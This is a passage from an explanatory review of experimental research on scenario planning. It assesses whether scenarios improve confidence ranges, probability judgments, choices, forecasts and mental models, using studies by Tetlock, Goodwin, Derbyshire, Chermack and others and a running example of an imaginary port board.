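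Researchers also disagree about whether the mechanism works as Schoemaker proposed. In their 2023 paper defending experiments, Derbyshire and colleagues argued that evidence was mounting against it, because neither the transport workshops nor their own similar experiment had reproduced his findings. Schoemaker (2023), in *Exploring scenario planning through controlled experimentation*, objected that they had overlooked Kuhn and Sniezek and misdescribed the workshops as finding the opposite of what he had found. Derbyshire and colleagues replied that they had written only that the workshops "did not replicate" his result. They agreed that his 1993 paper had not directly tested the conjunction fallacy. They had since tested it in a controlled experiment, then under peer review, but accepted that this one experiment could not settle the matter. They added that his original paper should have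 included the details he was now supplying, since other researchers need them to make fair comparisons.

The transport workshops are a weak test of this mechanism. The experts rated their confidence in advice about investments and never gave ranges for a forecast. They also read ready-made scenarios, whereas Derbyshire and colleagues describe writing narratives as the element that the two studies shared. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence because it was designed to test the conjunction fallacy. For a clear test, researchers could ask people how likely a whole story and each of its steps are, then check whether those who most overestimate the story's likelihood also widen their ranges most.

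### When open minds go too far

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring political experts' forecasts, ran scenario exercises with some of them and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Econlib (2006), the experts imagined many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

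Such a total is a mistake whatever later happens in Canada. If outcomes are mutually exclusive, only one of them can occur, and if the list also covers every possibility, the probabilities have to add up to exactly 100 percent. Suppose Marta works through some stories about where the big shipping lines will go by 2040:

| Outcome by 2040 | Before | After | After, rescaled to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
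| They still call directly | 70% | 60% | 43% |
| They use the rival hub, mainly because it has a deeper harbour | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| They use the rival hub, mainly because of a merger | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| Anything else | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Sum | 100% | 140% | 100% |

If Marta acted on the probabilities in the "After" column, she could end up paying $140 for four insurance contracts, one for each outcome, that each pay $100 if that outcome occurs. Exactly one outcome will occur, so she would then lose $40. Dividing each probability by 1.4 makes them add up to 100 percent, but it produces a forecast she never made. She had lowered the chance of direct calls from 70 to 60 percent, and rescaling lowers it further to 43. The rescaling doesn't show whether 43 percent is a better forecast than 70.

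Tetlock's explanation is that the experts divided a vague possibility, such as the breakup of Canada, into increasingly specific stories. Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each story is vivid and believable, and the experts find it "increasingly taxing" to remember everything else that could happen instead. This differs from the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a story as more likely than one of its own steps, but both errors come from finding detailed stories too believable. Tetlock's results therefore support half of Schoemaker's explanation, that stories raise the probabilities people assign, but count against the hope that they raise them by about the right amount.

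The exercises also made the experts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This finding is less secure than the finding that their probabilities added up incorrectly, because it depends on what happened in two countries. Canada, for example, stayed together. If Tetlock had run the same exercise about the Soviet Union in 1988, the experts who imagined its collapse most vividly might have been the most accurate.

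The scenario exercises most affected the experts who normally forecast well. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big theory, and "foxes", who are more open-minded and draw on many ideas. According to Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. In the scenario exercises, this openness made their forecasts worse. Econlib reports that foxes who specialized in the country in question inflated their probabilities the most, while hedgehogs dismissed the strange stories and avoided the error.

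Research on how experts explain the past fits this pattern. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that professional observers of world politics who held strong theories and preferred firm explanations were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way. This resistance could protect them from being swayed by a persuasive scenario, but it would also keep them from learning from a good one.

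This pattern is worrying for scenario planning because the exercises may most affect the people who least need them, while overconfident theorists ignore them. Two exercises with political experts can't support Econlib's broader conclusion that consultants who offer to cure overconfidence are overconfident about their own method, especially since the MBA students may well have needed wider ranges. But Tetlock did find a specific error that intuitive logics, the standard method, would hide because it usually avoids probabilities. A director could leave the workshop with beliefs that add up to 158 percent without anyone noticing, and those beliefs could still influence the vote on the terminal.

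A board can check for both problems with little effort. Before the workshop, the directors can look up how often their past 90 percent ranges contained the true figure, or start keeping a record if they have none. They have a reason to widen their ranges if they resemble Jon, but not if they resemble Marta. After the workshop, before the board discusses the terminal, each director can privately write a probability for every outcome on a complete list and add them up.

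## Do scenarios improve choices and forecasts in experiments?

Well-calibrated beliefs do not guarantee good choices, so some researchers have measured what people choose or predict after using scenarios, with mixed results. Scenarios made management students less sensitive to the wording of a choice, and led people managing an imaginary fishery to pick more robust strategies. But when business students forecast the next week's demand for phones and tablets, scenarios increased their errors by about 40 percent.

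### The same options in different words

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently between the same options when their description changes. Suppose a rival hub threatens 300 jobs at the imaginary port, and the board can choose between two plans. The first saves 100 jobs for certain. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 300 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. Equivalently, 200 people lose their jobs under the first plan, while under the second there is a one-in-three chance that nobody does and a two-in-three chance that all 300 do. People tend to prefer the certain plan when they hear about jobs saved, and the gamble when they hear about jobs lost.

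In the usual test, researchers randomly assign people to one of the two wordings. If 70 percent choose the certain plan under the first wording and 30 percent under the second, the framing gap is 40 percentage points. To test a planning technique, researchers check whether the gap is smaller among people who have used it. They don't need to know which plan is better, because the test measures coherence.

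*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias. It also improved the quality of the students' decisions more than traditional strategic planning tools did, which is a harder test than comparing scenario planning with no tool at all.

The reduction in framing bias may have been large. If the researchers split the students evenly between two methods and two wordings, and each student made a yes-or-no choice, the difference in choices between the two wordings would have had to shrink by about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. An effect that large would be worth replicating in a larger experiment.

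Scenarios might make people less susceptible to framing by giving them their own numbers to work from. A director who has worked out how many dockers the port would need in each of four futures learns little from a phrase like "100 jobs saved". But somebody has to word the scenarios too, and that wording could introduce a new frame. For example, "trade stays flat" could become "the port keeps all of today's traffic" or "the port misses a decade of growth".

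A smaller framing gap doesn't prove that people chose well. If an exercise confused the directors into choosing at random, about half would choose the certain plan under either wording and the gap would disappear. Meissner and Wulf's other finding, on decision quality, would rule this out if it were reliable, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the quality was self-reported.

### When people grade their own decisions

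*The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design* (Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso, 2023) relied on self-ratings alone. The participants were 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students in Denmark. They had ten minutes to choose between two product designs, using a report on each design's costs, sales, expected profit and carbon footprint. They then rated their agreement with 16 statements about their own decision-making, on a scale from 0 to 4. Next they chose between two new designs and rated themselves again. This time, 28 of them received a report that also covered two future scenarios for each design, and the other 19 received the same kind of report as before.

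The largest difference was on the statement "I understood the context of the decision I was being asked to make". Agreement rose by 0.11 points in the scenario group and fell by 0.42 in the other group, a gap of 0.53 points, or a little under half a standard deviation. The gap on considering uncertainty was 0.46 points. None of the differences was statistically significant. Even one significant result would have meant little, because with 16 statements chance alone would produce 0.8 on average.

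The published p-values also contain at least one error. The paper gives a p-value of 1.000 for transparency, which is possible only if the two groups changed by the same amount, and they did not. Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the statement about context, instead of the reported 0.06.

Part of the apparent benefit came from the comparison group getting worse. For example, the scenario group's ratings for keeping emotion out of the decision did not change on average, while the comparison group's fell by 0.21 points. The comparison group may have been bored, because it did the same task twice while the scenario group had something new to read.

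The students could also talk to others in their group before answering, so their ratings are not independent. The researchers assigned the students to groups at random but chose the employees' groups themselves, trying to balance jobs and knowledge of sustainability.

Parolin and colleagues conclude that scenarios tend to produce higher-quality decisions, but their data don't support this because nobody scored the designs that people chose. At most, the data are weak evidence that people feel better informed about a decision after reading scenarios. The only practice that got relatively worse was considering alternatives, by 0.16 points. The researchers suggest this is because the scenario group had more to read in the same ten minutes. The difference is too small to rely on, but in a board meeting of fixed length, time spent reading scenarios does leave less time for considering alternatives.

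### Cautious choices at an imaginary fishery

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that had to meet several objectives under great uncertainty. All the participants used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options. One version of the tool organized the information as scenarios and the other as forecasts. People who used the scenario version significantly more often chose robust strategies, which performed well over the full range of uncertainties.

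The Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Subaward*, a project description written before the results, set out a more ambitious plan to test whether scenarios help people design new options. Participants would start without the best strategy, an adaptive one, and the main measure would be how often they discovered it. In the published experiment, the two groups explored the options in similar ways and differed only in what they picked. The scenarios therefore seem to have changed how people judged the options without changing how they searched. However, the tool was already encouraging everyone to explore, which left little room for scenarios to increase exploration.

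Gong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the scenario group's greater attention to the worst futures. Whether the difference is an improvement depends on how likely those futures are. Suppose a fixed catch limit earns the fishery 100 if the fish stock is healthy and 20 if it is not, while an adaptive limit earns 80 either way. The adaptive limit is better on average if the chance of a healthy stock is below 75 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the fixed limit earns 92 on average, so someone who chooses the adaptive limit out of fear of the worst case gives up an average of 12.

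In the project's original design, participants learned that scientists disagreed about how many fish the stock could sustain. A manager would then have no good reason to trust a single figure of 90 percent, so caution looks wise. The researchers also planned the fishery so that one adaptive strategy would meet the objectives under a wide range of conditions. A technique that only made people more cautious would do well in such a task, just as a technique that only made people switch would do well in the business game that Healey and Hodgkinson used. Still, this is the best evidence that scenarios can change a strategic choice in a sensible direction, because the comparison group had a serious alternative and the result didn't depend on participants' own reports.

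### How two scenarios can spoil a forecast

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a task with a known answer. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 Bilkent University business students who were finishing a forecasting course saw charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, they forecast demand in week 21, stated how likely actual demand was to fall within 5 percent of their forecast, and decided how many units to produce, with a limit of 750 units in total.

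The researchers generated every series by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125, although the students didn't know this. Twenty-three students saw only the charts, 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and 22 read strongly worded versions.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) | Average chance of meeting demand |
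|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 | 44.9% |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 | 42.2% |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 | 42.6% |

Mild scenarios increased forecast error by about 1.0 standard deviations and strong ones by about 0.8, both large effects. A commercial forecasting program that used only past demand had an average error of 10.7 units.

The production orders had no single right answer. Making 125 units of each product gives the highest expected sales, about 696 units, but only a 50 percent chance of meeting demand for each product. Making 150 units of five products and none of the sixth raises the average chance to 77 percent but lowers expected sales to about 620. The researchers therefore counted how often one student's plan beat another's on both measures. On average, a plan made without scenarios beat 12.6 of the 23 plans in the mild-scenario group, while a plan from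 that group beat only 3.4 of the 23 made without scenarios.

The worse forecasts seem to explain the worse orders. When the researchers recalculated the orders with the program's forecasts instead of the students', and made each plan use the full 750 units, the groups no longer differed significantly.

One of the products, a phone called Product K, shows how two balanced scenarios can make a forecast worse. Its demand in the last five weeks was 105, 137, 134, 123 and 99 units. The average over all 20 weeks was about 122, and forecasting that average would have missed the true figure by only 3 units. But the last three figures look like a downward trend, and even without scenarios, people tend to read trends into random movements and give the latest figure too much weight.

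Now suppose a student also reads the two mild scenarios for Product K. In one, the phone is popular and economic conditions may raise demand slightly. In the other, the company is in a dispute with a supplier of a key part, and customers may buy less if they hear about it. Only the second scenario fits the recent drop, so the student takes it seriously, largely ignores the first, and concludes that demand is falling for a reason. She forecasts an even lower figure than she would have from the chart alone.

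The researchers' statistical model estimated that, for products with little noise, students without scenarios moved their forecasts by about 1.06 units for every unit that the latest figure lay above or below the average, while students with scenarios moved them by about 1.52 units. For Product K, the model implies a forecast of roughly 99 without scenarios, almost the same as last week's demand, and roughly 92 with them. For a product whose demand had just risen, the optimistic scenario would have raised the forecast instead, so the scenarios made forecasts less accurate without making them too high or too low on average.

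The researchers inferred that students ignored one of the scenarios but did not observe this directly. Another possible explanation is that the students behaved more sensibly. If a supplier dispute really might drive away a company's customers, a sudden drop in demand is evidence that they have started to leave. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that news of the dispute has cut average demand from 125 to 100. With Product K's noise, a figure of 99 is about 8.7 times as likely if the news is out as if it isn't, so the chance rises to 49 percent and the best forecast falls to about 113. A careful reader of the scenarios could therefore have moved their forecast towards the latest figure and been marked wrong, because the dispute was in the scenarios but not in the process that generated the demand data. This explains only part of the error, since 92 is well below 113.

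The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. Regardless of group, the students' stated confidence implied that demand typically varied by about 5 or 6 units. The true standard deviation was 12.5 units for half of the products and 25 for the others. Only 6 of the 408 estimates of this variation were too high.

Yet the students who had read the scenarios rated their usefulness for constructing forecasts at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the technique highly even though it made their work worse, which is a good reason to give little weight to the self-ratings in the studies of students and engineers.

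### Opposite scenarios and extreme forecasts

Showing people a second, contrasting scenario can make their forecasts more extreme, rather than more moderate as scenario planners hope. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to assume that a best-case or worst-case scenario would come true and to forecast product demand or a stock market index. Some people saw only that scenario, while others also saw its opposite. Those who saw both gave higher forecasts for the best case and lower forecasts for the worst, and were more confident in them.

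This is an understandable mistake in reasoning. Suppose Jon reads only about a trade boom and says container traffic would grow by 6 percent a year in that world. If he also reads about a trade war, he may say 7 percent, because the boom now looks better by comparison. But the trade war happens in a different future, so it is no evidence of how fast traffic would grow in a boom.

Contrast could improve or worsen the final decision. If Jon uses his two forecasts as the ends of a range, contrast might turn a range of 0 to 6 percent into one of −1 to 7 percent. Jon's ranges are usually too narrow, so this could help him by accident. But if the board uses the same forecasts to compare options, the whole terminal will look more profitable in the boom and more ruinous in the trade war than it should, and the directors will be too sure of both figures.

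Adding a moderate scenario does not clearly help. In their review of earlier work, Goodwin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and moderate scenarios along with past sales figures. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Readers may also treat the moderate scenario as the forecast and forget the extremes.

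Goodwin and colleagues suggest having separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, or appointing a devil's advocate to make sure each is considered. Separate groups might also avoid the contrast effect, provided each group writes down its forecasts before hearing about the other's scenario.

### Strategic decisions and weekly forecasts

The students who forecast demand for phones had demand data from 20 recent weeks. The program's results show that these data were enough for a fairly good forecast, so the scenarios mostly gave the students reasons to misread them. A port board choosing a terminal has no series of past terminals to average, so scenarios may fill a gap there instead of competing with better evidence. This suggests keeping scenarios out of routine forecasts that have good data behind them, at least until somebody finds a way to use them without doing harm.

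The two tasks also required different kinds of thinking. A student who has to give one number must reconcile two stories, and the easiest way is to drop one. Someone comparing fishing strategies can consider how each would do in every future. Standard scenario planning involves the second kind of thinking, which counts in its favour. The phone experiment is therefore strong evidence about giving scenarios to demand forecasters, but much weaker evidence about strategy workshops. In their reply to critics, Derbyshire and colleagues distinguish between experiments with unrepresentative participants and those with unrepresentative tasks. The phone experiment has both problems when used as evidence about strategy workshops.

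Scenarios may also look better when the measure is subjective. The clearest harm appeared where researchers could compare answers with a known truth, while two of the more favourable findings, on decision quality, came from people rating themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gong and colleagues observed actual choices and the framing test did not rely on self-ratings. But in both of those studies success meant caution or consistency, and neither shows that people who used scenarios got better results by another standard.

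Whether people write scenarios or only read them could matter too, as it seems to have in the older experiments on confidence. People may find their own stories more plausible and so take the unwelcome ones more seriously. But reading alone cannot explain the harm in the phone experiment, since the people at the imaginary fishery didn't write theirs either.

Studies of people who write their own scenarios rarely measure whether their forecasts or choices improve. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, trained 40 Turkish students in a brainstorming technique and asked them what might follow within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. Every student wrote three to six scenarios, so the study can relate the scenarios to the forecasts but cannot show whether writing them made the forecasts better. Nobody could score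 the forecasts, either, unless Turkey imposed the ban.

More recent work has not filled this gap. The 2025 experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues on the words "probable", "plausible" and "surprising" measured estimates, not choices. Asking for "surprising" instead of "plausible" values widened people's ranges by 0.66 standard deviations for house prices, but by only 0.29 for deaths from Covid-19. More complicated diagrams of causes made no significant difference in either case. A board that wants its members to consider more extreme futures can therefore try asking for "surprising" values before it tries more complicated diagrams, although nobody has tested whether the wider ranges lead to better decisions.

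Researchers could use the phone task to test cheaply whether writing scenarios affects people differently from reading them. Everyone would see the same charts, but one group would write an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, another would read finished ones, and a third would get none. If writing removed the whole harm of about one standard deviation, 16 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from reading. Having the same chance of detecting a difference half that size would take 63 per group, or 189 people in all.

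## Do scenarios change how people see the future?

People who take part in scenario exercises often describe themselves differently afterwards, for example as more intuitive and less rational. There is much less evidence that their beliefs about the world have changed, and few researchers have checked whether any change lasted. This matters because, in Chermack's theory, every later benefit comes from changed mental models.

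### What a changed mental model looks like

*Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) distinguishes two senses in which researchers use the term "mental model". One is what a person thinks, such as their beliefs about shipping lines, and the other is how they think, such as whether they prefer logic or hunches.

Content can change in several ways. Suppose Jon, at the imaginary port, believes that container traffic depends on tariffs, ship sizes and the regional population. In the workshop he might learn of a new cause, such as the depth of the rival port's harbour. He might see a new link between things he already knew about, for instance that shipping lines drop ports of call after they merge. He might also widen his range of estimates for future traffic, or stop assuming that the big ships will always come.

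Ranges and assumptions are fairly easy to measure, because Jon can state a high and a low value, or say how likely it is that the big ships will still call in 2040. To measure causes and links, researchers can ask him to draw a map with arrows from causes to effects. Say he draws six arrows before the workshop and nine after it, and five appear both times. The two maps then share five of ten distinct arrows, an overlap of 50 percent. Some of that change may have nothing to do with the workshop, because people rarely draw the same map twice. If directors who skipped the workshop also draw two maps, and theirs overlap by 70 percent, the workshop accounts for only about 20 points of the change in Jon's.

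Some of the new arrows may be wrong, so a map with more arrows isn't necessarily better. A stricter test would be to give Jon the history of a foreign port that the workshop never mentioned, ending just after the port's biggest customer merged with a competitor, and ask him what happened next.

All this takes time, and questionnaires about style are much quicker. In *Effects of scenario planning on participant mental models*, Glick, Chermack and colleagues (2012) aimed to assess changes in style. According to Frith and Tapinos, Glick and colleagues recognized both senses of "mental model" but noted that drawing out the content of people's mental models is harder than identifying styles a researcher can test. The drawback is that style and content can change separately. Jon could learn a great deal about shipping and keep his style, or start trusting his hunches without learning anything about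 it.

### Surveys of thinking style

*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) reports the largest changes. Its full title refers to four companies, but the results cover 170 people from ten organizations, ranging from line workers to executives. In a series of workshops, participants ranked the uncertainties facing their organization, chose two for a matrix, commented on scenarios the researchers had written, and plotted the risk and return of their main decisions in each scenario. Before and after the workshops, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with 25 statements about how they make decisions. A comparison group of 44 people rated the same statements twice without doing any scenario work.

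| Style | What a high scorer does | Scenario group | Effect size (standard deviations) | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Checks facts, decides systematically | 3.78 → 2.71 | 1.31 | 2.97 → 2.96 |
| Intuitive | Trusts instinct and feelings | 2.91 → 4.02 | 1.51 | 2.68 → 2.66 |
| Dependent | Relies on other people's advice | 2.85 → 3.57 | 1.03 | 2.89 → 2.96 |
| Avoidant | Puts decisions off | 2.36 → 1.67 | 0.73 | 2.31 → 2.77 |
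| Spontaneous | Makes snap decisions | 2.54 → 1.85 | 0.73 | 3.01 → 2.94 |

These effects are very large and unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers didn't test whether the two groups' changes differed, but judging by their published figures, all five differences would have been statistically significant.

The bigger problem is that the groups differed. The researchers chose the comparison group from people who were willing to fill in the survey twice. Of those who gave their details, 41 percent of the comparison group had been with their organization for more than ten years, against 13 percent of the scenario group. Nearly half of the comparison group had already taken part in a scenario exercise, against about a quarter of the scenario group. The comparison group also began with a much lower rational score, so the scenario group's score had more room to drop.

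The survey is meant to measure habits, but participants retook it as the workshops ended, before they had much chance to form new ones. Their answers may reflect a change in how they saw themselves, or what they thought the facilitators wanted to hear.

Other surveys by Chermack and his collaborators have similar weaknesses. *Drivers and outcomes of scenario planning* (Chermack and Nimon, 2013) also linked scenario planning to intuitive and dependent decision-making styles, but it relied on people's own perceptions and had no random assignment. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions of Learning Organization Characteristics* (Haeffner, Leone and colleagues, 2012) asked participants how well their organization learned and adapted. Ratings improved on six of the questionnaire's seven dimensions.

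But ratings did not improve in every study. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, followed 42 people in four organizations through about four months of scenario work, without a comparison group. Participants rated their organization's agility, or ability to respond quickly to change, by scoring from 0 to 6 how well it set strategy, noticed changes, tested responses and carried them out. None of the four average ratings changed by more than 0.11 points, and no change was statistically significant. The study was small, but its confidence intervals make an average change of more than about a third of a point unlikely.

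If participants always told researchers what they hoped to hear, the agility ratings should have risen too. That makes it a little harder to dismiss the change in decision styles as politeness. But the agility ratings could have stayed flat even if people learned a lot. Marta might discover in the workshop how slowly the port reacts to its rivals and lower her score, while someone who leaves more hopeful might raise theirs, so the average might not move.

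### Is a more intuitive style better?

Bodin and colleagues predicted that participants would become less rational and more intuitive, which they consider an improvement. They argue that working through several futures is like creating memories of them, which gives people more experience to draw on when they face a real choice. They also think a rational style can make people overlook good options that don't fit the supposedly best or most logical answer.

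But intuition needs feedback as well as experience. A pilot who has steered thousands of ships into the port found out within minutes whether each hunch was right. A director who votes on one terminal a decade gets almost no feedback, and reading four scenarios doesn't supply any, because the futures in them haven't happened. If the scenario team has misunderstood how shipping lines choose their hubs, the directors will recall that mistake as if they had learned it from experience.

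The survey's statements also make the shift look less attractive. People with high intuitive scores tend to agree that feeling a decision is right matters more than having a rational reason for it, and those with low rational scores are less inclined to say they double-check their sources. A board about to borrow heavily for a terminal needs to check its sources and explain its reasons to lenders. Bodin and colleagues list difficulty in explaining decisions as a pitfall of the intuitive style.

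Less avoidance and fewer snap decisions would be more clearly welcome, if the declines are real. In Hodgkinson and Wright's failed exercise at Beta Co, for instance, managers avoided a stressful choice. Researchers could check whether avoidance fell by counting the decisions a board postponed in the six months before and after the workshops, and doing the same for a similar board that had no workshops.

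### Why "plausible" may not stretch people's thinking

In their 2025 experiment on the words "probable", "plausible" and "surprising", Derbyshire and colleagues asked people about a specific quantity instead of asking them to describe themselves. Advocates of intuitive logics think that probabilities tie people to the past and that asking for "plausible" extremes frees them from it.

Derbyshire and colleagues doubted this. Earlier research suggested that people judge an outcome plausible if it fits what they already know, which is also roughly how they judge whether it is probable. A surprising outcome clashes with their expectations, so asking for surprises should direct their attention to possibilities they would normally leave out.

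Before giving their high and low values for house prices, participants saw one version of the diagram that led to high prices and another that led to low ones. The starting price was £264,244. They did the same for monthly Covid-19 deaths in England six months ahead, starting from 2,989. Some diagrams were simple and others more complex. If we give the two kinds equal weight, the average answers for house prices were:

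| Word in the question | Low value | High value | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £232,000 | £307,000 | £76,000 |
| Plausible | £222,000 | £313,000 | £91,000 |
| Surprising | £191,000 | £385,000 | £193,000 |

Replacing "probable" with "plausible" widened the average range by about £16,000. Replacing "plausible" with "surprising" widened it by another £102,000.

The word "plausible" may still broaden people's thinking a little. The researchers had predicted that it would produce wider ranges than "probable", and for house prices it did, although the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. With about 88 people per word, the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a little over half a standard deviation, so the effect is probably not large enough to justify building a method around the word.

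The Covid-19 results are much less reliable. Among people who saw the complex diagram, "surprising" ranges were slightly narrower on average than "plausible" ones, at about 10,100 deaths against 10,700. The overall difference came from those who saw the simple diagram, whose "surprising" ranges averaged about 39,900 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 124,000. In a group of 44, a single guess of around 800,000 deaths could produce a standard deviation that large. The evidence in favor of the word "surprising" therefore comes mostly from the house-price results.

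The researchers also asked participants how well 11 statements described the word they had been given. In the "surprising" group, answers about whether an outcome was likely and whether it followed from a compelling story tended to rise and fall together, as if both meant "unsurprising". Those given "plausible" or "probable" distinguished the two ideas somewhat better.

The similarity between "plausible" and "probable" is a problem for intuitive logics because the values from stage four become the ends of the scenario matrix. At the imaginary port, the group decided that the lowest plausible outcome was flat trade. As a result, none of its four scenarios includes a fall in trade, and the board never compares its options for that case, however imaginative the stories are otherwise. If the group would have given much the same answer when asked for a probable low, it gained very little by avoiding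 probabilities.

Derbyshire and colleagues propose asking for "surprising" high and low values in stage four and keeping the other stages unchanged. Somebody at the port might suggest that trade could halve, and the group would have to work out how that could happen. Directors might dismiss the result as fantasy, however. Frith and Tapinos cite advice from Hodgkinson and Healey that scenarios should be plausible enough for people to engage with but challenging enough to test their assumptions. A group could meet both aims by choosing surprising values first and looking for believable causes afterwards, as long as it doesn't drop an outcome just because the first explanation seems weak.

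The word "surprising" seems to have prompted people to bring up possibilities they could already imagine. The researchers assigned people to the words at random, so the three groups should have held similar beliefs about house prices, and the experiment doesn't show that the word changed anyone's mental model. A board might benefit from considering such possibilities even if its members learned nothing new about how trade works.

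### What might cause the change

Other small details of an exercise can influence people's thinking. In *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) gave volunteers short descriptions of organizations such as a zoo and a confectionery company. Each description had a high-threat and a low-threat version. Crawford then tested the volunteers' creative thinking, causal reasoning and evaluations, and found that even very small changes in the information could bias them in several ways.

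Suppose two port boards receive briefings with the same facts, but one briefing dwells on the rival hub and the other has a calmer tone. The boards might draw different cause maps, and a before-and-after study would count both as changed thinking. Crawford lists a lack of control conditions among the limitations of the work, so the work is stronger evidence that people are easily influenced than that scenario exercises improve or worsen their thinking.

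Frith and Tapinos tried to work out which features of a scenario exercise change people's thinking, and under what conditions. They used realist synthesis, a way of reviewing evidence that looks for how people's reasoning links an action to its result. For example, a camera in a car park may reduce theft by making thieves think about getting caught or by reminding drivers to lock their cars, and either effect depends on the circumstances.

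They drew on published work and on three workshops that Frith ran in the English National Health Service. They identified eight conditions that may help an exercise change people's thinking: uncertainty about the future, a culture of learning, support from leaders, enough time, freedom to disagree safely, follow-up after the first exercise, a varied group, and participants with suitable personalities. They also identified 15 mechanisms, such as conversation, contact with unusual outsiders and having to spell out assumptions. In one example from Shell, executives described the future they expected and then found it hard to believe. In another example, participants from a drinks manufacturer began to link causes that they had previously thought irrelevant to their business. A cause map could record this kind of change.

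This evidence is better for generating ideas than for testing them. Frith and Tapinos set out to explain how scenario planning works rather than to test whether it works. Their workshops had no comparison groups and typically fewer than 20 participants, who were surveyed only afterwards. Most participants agreed that exploring scenarios had affected how they saw the forces shaping their unit's future, but the surveys didn't measure what they had believed beforehand. The theory is also hard to refute because it lists eight helpful conditions, and a practitioner can nearly always blame a failed exercise on a missing one.

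Their most useful conclusion may be that only four of the 15 mechanisms are specific to scenarios: memorable stories, contrasting futures, working through consequences, and the tendency to find a detailed chain of events too believable. Other planning tools can supply most of the rest. The port could get good conversation and an outsider's view by inviting a shipping analyst to a well-run meeting. If the four mechanisms matter, directors who spend a day working with scenarios should revise their cause maps more, and predict the foreign port's history better, than directors who spend it with the analyst.

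### How long the change lasts

Frith and Tapinos quote one definition of a mental model as "relatively enduring". By that definition, a survey on the last day of a workshop cannot establish that a mental model has changed, because the new way of thinking may not last. They note a lack of studies that follow people over time.

One of the few studies to do so is *Co-imagining future scenarios can enhance environmental actors' empathy toward future generations*, by Galang, Bennett and colleagues (2025). They held a two-day workshop in Nova Scotia for 18 people with some responsibility for decisions about the Bay of Fundy coast, including officials, researchers and farmers. The participants wrote stories about the bay in 2072. Before the workshop, at the end of it and three months later, they rated six feelings, such as compassion and tenderness, towards the bay's wildlife, the people who depend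 on the bay now and those who will depend on it in future.

Empathy for wildlife and future people rose sharply during the workshop, but empathy for present people did not change significantly. The increase for future people remained after three months. In a smaller workshop in Quebec, with nine usable pairs of responses, only empathy for future people rose significantly, and that increase also lasted.

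Neither workshop had a comparison group, and the scenarios were only part of the programme. In Nova Scotia, participants also watched a documentary about the landscape and shared their favourite memories of the bay, which might have raised their empathy for its wildlife without any scenarios. *Participatory Scenario Planning* (2025), a companion paper by Galang's group, presents such workshops as a way to build trust and systems thinking, meaning attention to how the parts of a system affect one another. Systems thinking is much closer to a mental model than empathy is. A rise in empathy is not evidence of systems thinking, since someone can feel more for future farmers without understanding how a sea wall affects a marsh.

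The evidence that the increase lasted is also limited. The researchers compared ratings at the end of the workshop with ratings three months later, and 16 of the 18 people in Nova Scotia answered the second time. With 16 people, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in empathy of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Only seven people in Quebec provided both sets of ratings, so the study could have missed an even larger fall there. Some of the gain may therefore have faded.

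Galang and colleagues suggest that helping to create scenarios may have a more lasting effect than encountering them. They cite an earlier study by Blythe and others (2021), in which exposure to future scenarios raised empathy at first but not in the longer term. The suggestion is reasonable, but the studies differed in other ways, and nobody can tell from two workshops without comparison groups how much of the difference came from writing the stories.

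Scenarios are also meant to inform decisions that take much longer than three months. The port's board might vote a year after its workshop and revisit the project several times during construction. Researchers would have to ask the directors to redraw their cause maps after a year, without first reminding them of the scenarios, to find out whether they still think differently.

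## Do scenarios make people more flexible and readier to change strategy?

After a day of working with scenarios, transport experts became somewhat more willing to keep their investment options open. In a business game, scenarios also helped players switch to a strategy that worked. Both findings are encouraging, but the transport study had 27 participants and no comparison group, and players could win the game only by switching strategies.

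### Keeping options open and giving up a strategy

Strategic flexibility means keeping options open so that an organization can change its plan at an acceptable cost. The imaginary port would be flexible if its board built one berth and reserved land for more. Strategic persistence means keeping to a strategy that once worked after conditions have changed. The port would be persisting if it had grown rich by courting the big shipping lines and kept courting them after they had moved to the rival hub.

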